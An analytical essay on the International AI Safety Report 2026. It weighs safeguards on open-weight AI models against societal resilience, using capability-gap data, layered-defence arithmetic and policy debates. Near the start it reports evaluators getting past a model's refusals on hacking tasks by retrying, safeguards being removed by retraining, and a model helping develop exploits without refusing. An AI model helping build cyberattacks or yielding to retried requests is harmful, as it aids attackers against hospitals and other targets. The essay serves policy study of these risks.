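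Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, though often they may not need to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped develop exploits without refusing.

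No provider monitors people who run a model on their own computers. However, the largest models need powerful machines that most people have to rent, so cloud companies could in principle look for misuse. Goemans and colleagues consider identity checks, automated scans of customers' activity and alerts for unusual amounts of computing, but they warn that privacy law, contracts and cost may rule these out. Cloud monitoring may also be useful only briefly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year.

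Open weights have benefits too, including for resilience. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and no provider can change or withdraw the model once the hospital depends on it. Researchers can study open-weight models for flaws, and communities can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. A ban on open releases would take these tools away from attackers, but also from defenders with small budgets.

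Developers can try to make the weights themselves safer by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to resist tampering. But filtering may also remove useful knowledge, and researchers have disabled other safeguards by retraining. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there are fundamental limits to safeguarding and monitoring open-weight models.

All this matters more because the best open-weight models were, by the report's estimate, less than one year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks.

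### How the report relates safeguards and resilience

Sections 3.4 and 3.5 are adjacent but hardly refer to each other. Section 3.4 lists incident reporting among its mitigations but does not mention resilience by name. Section 3.5 mentions open-weight models only in a cross-reference that appears to be a mistake, since it points to section 3.4 for technical safeguards that section 3.3 covers. Neither 2026 section repeats the 2025 edition's suggestion that stronger defences could keep the marginal risk of new releases low.

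A reader can still combine these points into an argument for society to put more effort into resilience. If open-weight models will have a dangerous capability within a year, safeguards on closed models can keep it from most attackers for about that long. After that, an attacker refused by a closed model can switch to an open one, and most of the remaining protection is outside the model.

The International AI Safety Report supplies the premises of this argument but does not draw its conclusion. It describes resilience as a complement to risk management and technical safeguards and never ranks it against them. The argument also assumes that developers will keep publishing the weights of their most capable models. A government that doubted society's defences could accept the report's premises and restrict releases instead.

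### An illustration of missing layers

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on model-level safeguards. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to use AI in a serious attack, and refusal training stops 80% of them, the provider's monitoring stops 80% of the rest, and society's defences stop 90% of those that remain.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
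| Left after refusal training | 200 | 1,000 |
| Left after monitoring | 40 | 1,000 |
| Left after society's defences | 4 | 100 |

With all three layers, 0.4% of attempts succeed. Without the two model-level layers, 10% do. To get back to 0.4%, society would have to stop 99.6% of attempts instead of 90%, which means stopping 96 of every 100 attempts it would otherwise miss.

It would be wrong to conclude that model-level safeguards matter more than resilience. The share of attempts that succeed is

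(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.004

Halving any of the three factors halves the result. Cutting the share of attempts that get past society's defences from 10% to 5% would help exactly as much as cutting the share that get past a monitoring system from 20% to 10%. The better investment is whichever improvement costs less, but there is little evidence about how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harm, let alone what they cost. Once users have removed an open-weight model's safeguards, society's defences are the only factor left to improve.

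The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, so that an attacker who gets past one is no more likely than anyone else to get past the next, but real attackers differ in skill. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attempts come from experts whom neither model-level layer ever stops, and that each layer stops eight in nine of the other attempts. Each layer alone still stops 80% of all attempts, but together they let through 111 instead of 40, of which 11 succeed instead of four. Removing both layers makes successful attacks nine times as common, rather than 25 times.

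Model-level safeguards therefore protect less against experts than their average success rates suggest. They are most useful against the much larger number of people who need a model's help because they lack skill. The table also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although more people might try if they knew that no provider was watching.

### How small risks add up

It is sensible for developers to consider a model's marginal risk before publishing it, because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. But the small increases in risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about can compound quickly.

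Suppose that ten releases each raise the total risk by 5%, which a government considers acceptable. The total after all ten is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

The risk has risen by 63%, although no single developer did anything the government would have objected to. The increase is more than ten times 5% because each release adds 5% of a total that earlier releases have already raised. This calculation also assumes that the releases are independent, so each adds its 5% whatever the others do. If two models were very similar, the second would add less.

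That overlap creates another problem when two companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same month. Each can truthfully say that its own release makes almost no difference, because the other model will be available anyway. Both releases pass the test, but the danger still increases. Measuring each release against a fixed baseline, such as the models available in January 2025, would show the total increase, but not which company should hold back.

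Resilience could offset the increase. To return to the original level after ten releases, society would have to reduce the risk by 39%, or by just under 5% after each release. A single round of investment would not be enough if developers kept publishing better models. Better defences also keep marginal risk low, which makes the next model easier to approve. Developers may respond by releasing more dangerous models, and the public could pay for protection without becoming any safer.

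### The adaptation buffer

Even if safeguards on closed models delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, defenders can use the time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this period an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when the capability is widely available.

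Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out that training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while reaching any given level of performance gets cheaper. Governments can therefore follow the frontier by watching a few companies with huge data centres. But to stop people from getting AI help with making smallpox, they have to control a fixed capability that more people can afford every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

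Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown had analysed the same process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Cheaper computing and better algorithms have an "access effect", which lets more people train a model of a given quality, and a "performance effect", which lets everyone train a better model than before. Because of the performance effect, the companies that spend the most tend to discover new capabilities first. This gives everyone else a warning if those companies test their models and share what they find.

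Whether the warning is long enough depends on a comparison:

time needed for the defence ≤ warning before the capability appears + time until open-weight models catch up

Suppose a hospital needs two years to divide its network and replace its oldest machines, and open-weight models are six months behind the leading closed models. To finish by the time open-weight models have the capability it is worried about, the hospital has to start 18 months before any model has it. If it waits until a closed model demonstrates the capability, it will be exposed for 18 months.

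Some of the defences in earlier sections show how widely the times vary.

| Defence | Time it took or will take |
|---|---|
| Organisations fix half of the critical flaws that attackers are known to use | About 55 days |
| The US policy on DNA screening goes from publication to full force | 11 months |
| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine goes from published genome to US authorisation | 11 months |
| US agencies adopt post-quantum key exchange for their most important systems | About four years |

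Most of these take longer than the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking skills. The comparison makes the slower defences look worse than they are, because work on them can start before a new model appears. Stockpiling masks and replacing old encryption already make sense given what is known today. But waiting to see what frontier models can do before reacting would work only for the fastest measures, such as software patches.

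Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, for instance by releasing open-weight equivalents later. The other is to forecast capabilities better, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with biology. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were close to doing so. Giving defenders access first, as in Project Glasswing, makes better use of the buffer but doesn't lengthen it.

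The buffer can also end early if thieves steal the weights of a closed model, which would give them its full capabilities immediately, without safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Fixing the weaknesses in hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

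Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Goemans and colleagues give reasons to take this seriously. Once someone publishes a method for combining a model with better tools, anyone can copy it. Models can also perform better with more computing time. DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working on its answers.

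Open-weight models are often cheap enough to try a task many times. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and calculated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make more than 40 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help with problems that a model solves occasionally, but not with problems it cannot solve at all.

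For some attacks, there is little buffer left. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It produced attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's code is public, so a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is while users are still waiting for the update. This partly offsets Mozilla's success at finding and repairing flaws. Mozilla could respond by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and sending it out, which takes far less time than overhauling a hospital's network.

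### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and look up when closed models first reached that score.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capabilities | 3 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General capabilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
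| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The report could have been more precise about the gap. A caption puts it at approximately one year and credits Epoch AI's data, but before the report's evidence cutoff, Epoch AI had used the same index to calculate an average gap of three months. The two figures may reflect different methods, but they have very different implications for a hospital trying to plan ahead.

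The figures in the table do not show a clear trend, because they come from different tests and models. CAISI measured one model, for example, while Epoch AI's average covers the best open-weight models available over several months. AISI used a consistent method and found that the gap in hacking skills, which was between six and ten months for models released in most of 2025, had since narrowed.

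Each estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI gave the open-weight Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 on its index of general capability when the model came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 appeared to be at least five months behind. But the uncertainty range for K2.6, 148 to 159, includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6.

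In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was further behind closed models on a long attack than on short tasks. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Long attacks require a model to plan and to recover from mistakes, so a model can be closer to the frontier on individual skills than on a whole operation. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

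Benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, in ways that tests do not capture well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was also well behind the leading American models.

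One reason for the distance is that closed models improved abruptly in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If they do, defenders will face a sudden increase in the hacking ability of models that anyone can download, and an average gap in months is little help in estimating how large that increase will be.

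### What American chip rules may change

The companies behind the leading open-weight models, including Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese, so American export controls could affect the buffer. Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to train models on chips that they could not import. On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

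The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The estimate comes from unnamed sources and covers only one company.

By a simple calculation, such a delay could give defenders about three more months on average. Suppose each new open-weight model is four months behind closed models when it comes out. If releases are six months apart, the gap grows to ten months before the next release narrows it again, and averages seven. If they are a year apart, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. Defenders would gain less if other developers kept to their old schedules or published strong models in between.

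Three more months would help a software company more than a vaccine manufacturer. The rule also doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded. Toner similarly argues that chip controls can limit who trains the most advanced models but cannot stop someone from running an older one on a few processors in a basement. Money may matter as much as chips. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising funds as early as late 2026, and this to affect their models three to nine months later.

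### The case for making resilience central

Some researchers would give resilience a much larger role than the International AI Safety Report does. The report covers resilience in the last of the five sections in its chapter on managing risk and presents it as an addition to other measures. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it "the most neglected component today" among defences against AI risks and argue that it must become central. All three contributed to the report, and their essay is in effect a criticism of its emphasis.

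They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what training models to behave well or restricting access to them can achieve. They also expect the speed of AI's effects on society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. If they are right, there is time to reform institutions, and the reforms will strongly influence how things turn out.

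The second point can also count against resilience. Hospitals that are slow to adopt AI will probably also be slow to replace old software and rehearse for emergencies. A small criminal group has no procurement rules and can start using a new model the day it comes out. Slow institutional change might therefore delay the defences more than the attacks.

A neglected measure may be a good use of additional money because the cheapest improvements are still available, and the small sums in the previous section support this. But this does not mean that resilience could replace other safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that it could, since they want a broad portfolio that includes alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. In their essay, they announce a research organisation that will study how to improve resilience, so the essay is more an agenda than a report of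 results.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* also supports this position, arguing that controlling which AI systems exist and who can use them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control prevents beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Limiting what models know about viruses may hinder vaccine researchers, for example, while masks protect people without hindering research. Some resilience measures do burden legitimate users, though, such as DNA screening that delays orders.

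### The case for keeping controls on models

Goemans and colleagues also want more resilience, but as a complement to several kinds of control. They point out that governing AI through its models largely depends on closed models staying ahead of open ones. The smaller the lead, the less it matters what a closed model refuses to do. They therefore propose rules for other parts of the system, including the companies that build products on AI models, the agents that act for users and the cloud services that run them. They see resilience as a way to deal with the harms that all these controls fail to prevent.

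They answer two objections. The first is that the underlying model still determines what is possible, since many of the best demonstrations of added tools used models at or near the frontier. They agree that the model matters, but reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best results still require the best model. The second objection is that their alternatives are premature and would spread regulators' efforts too thinly. They concede that some alternatives may not work, but argue that it is better to find out before controls on models have failed. This is a good reason to do research but a weaker reason to impose new obligations.

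In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, focus on the decision to release a model. They propose tiers of access based on how safe a developer can show a model to be. Most models could stay open to everyone. Developers would share the weights of riskier but scientifically valuable models only with researchers whose identity and security they had checked, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other users could work with a model in a protected environment without downloading it.

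At the same time, society would prepare through public education, incident response teams and exercises that simulate attacks with open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues write that this preparation must "reinforce, not replace" the governance of AI models. Even good controls will let some harm through, but without them there could be more harm than any response team can handle. The illustration of missing layers supports their view.

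Tiered release needs nearly every leading developer to take part, a weakness that Özcan and colleagues themselves describe. In 2025 Anthropic applied extra precautions to its closed Claude Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure the ability to help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but the example shows that one company's caution does not bind another. Licence terms are a poor substitute for agreement, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

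Even if only half of the leading developers delayed their riskiest open releases, attackers might have to wait longer or use a weaker model, and defenders would have more time to prepare. Tiered release and resilience therefore depend on each other more than the debate over open and closed models suggests.

### Harms that society may be unable to absorb

The strongest reservations about relying on resilience concern attacks so severe that a single success would be a disaster. A country cannot learn from a series of engineered pandemics the way a bank can absorb thousands of small frauds and learn from each.

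The invented success rates from earlier show why this matters. Suppose ten groups attempt a biological attack over some period. If each has a 0.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 4%

If each of ten independent attacks has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Defences that stop nine attacks in ten would be excellent against fraud but could still leave a catastrophe more likely than not. RAND's finding that attackers currently have the advantage in biology suggests that even stopping 90% of attacks may be optimistic.

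*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, concludes that governments should keep such capabilities away from terrorists altogether. It proposes tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft and building safeguards into AI systems. Toner agrees that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people and that society is not ready to prevent it. She disagrees about the remedy because, as a given capability gets cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people with ever less powerful computers, making the controls more invasive and less effective.

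The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a similar exchange. Its essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* responds to a critic who argues that cyber and biological risks justify restrictions on what companies may release. The essay describes the drawbacks of such powers and proposes ways to improve resilience without them. It also raises the question of why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. This reluctance is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on resilience, because defences that have not been funded do not protect people from models that are already available.

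The argument from severity applies mainly to absorbing and recovering from harm. DNA screening is also a resilience measure under section 3.5's definition, and it works before anyone is infected. Someone who thinks a pandemic would be too severe to absorb therefore has a reason to support both screening and limits on dangerous models. The argument is a stronger objection to a plan that accepts open releases of such models and relies on vaccines and hospitals to deal with the consequences.

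Toner accepts that adaptation may not be enough. She writes that she does not like society's chances if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI, and is much less confident that adaptation would help against systems that escape human control. Her disagreement with Hendrycks and his co-authors is therefore partly about time. A ban that holds for two years could be valuable if a government used that time to build defences, but close to useless if it treated the ban as the solution.
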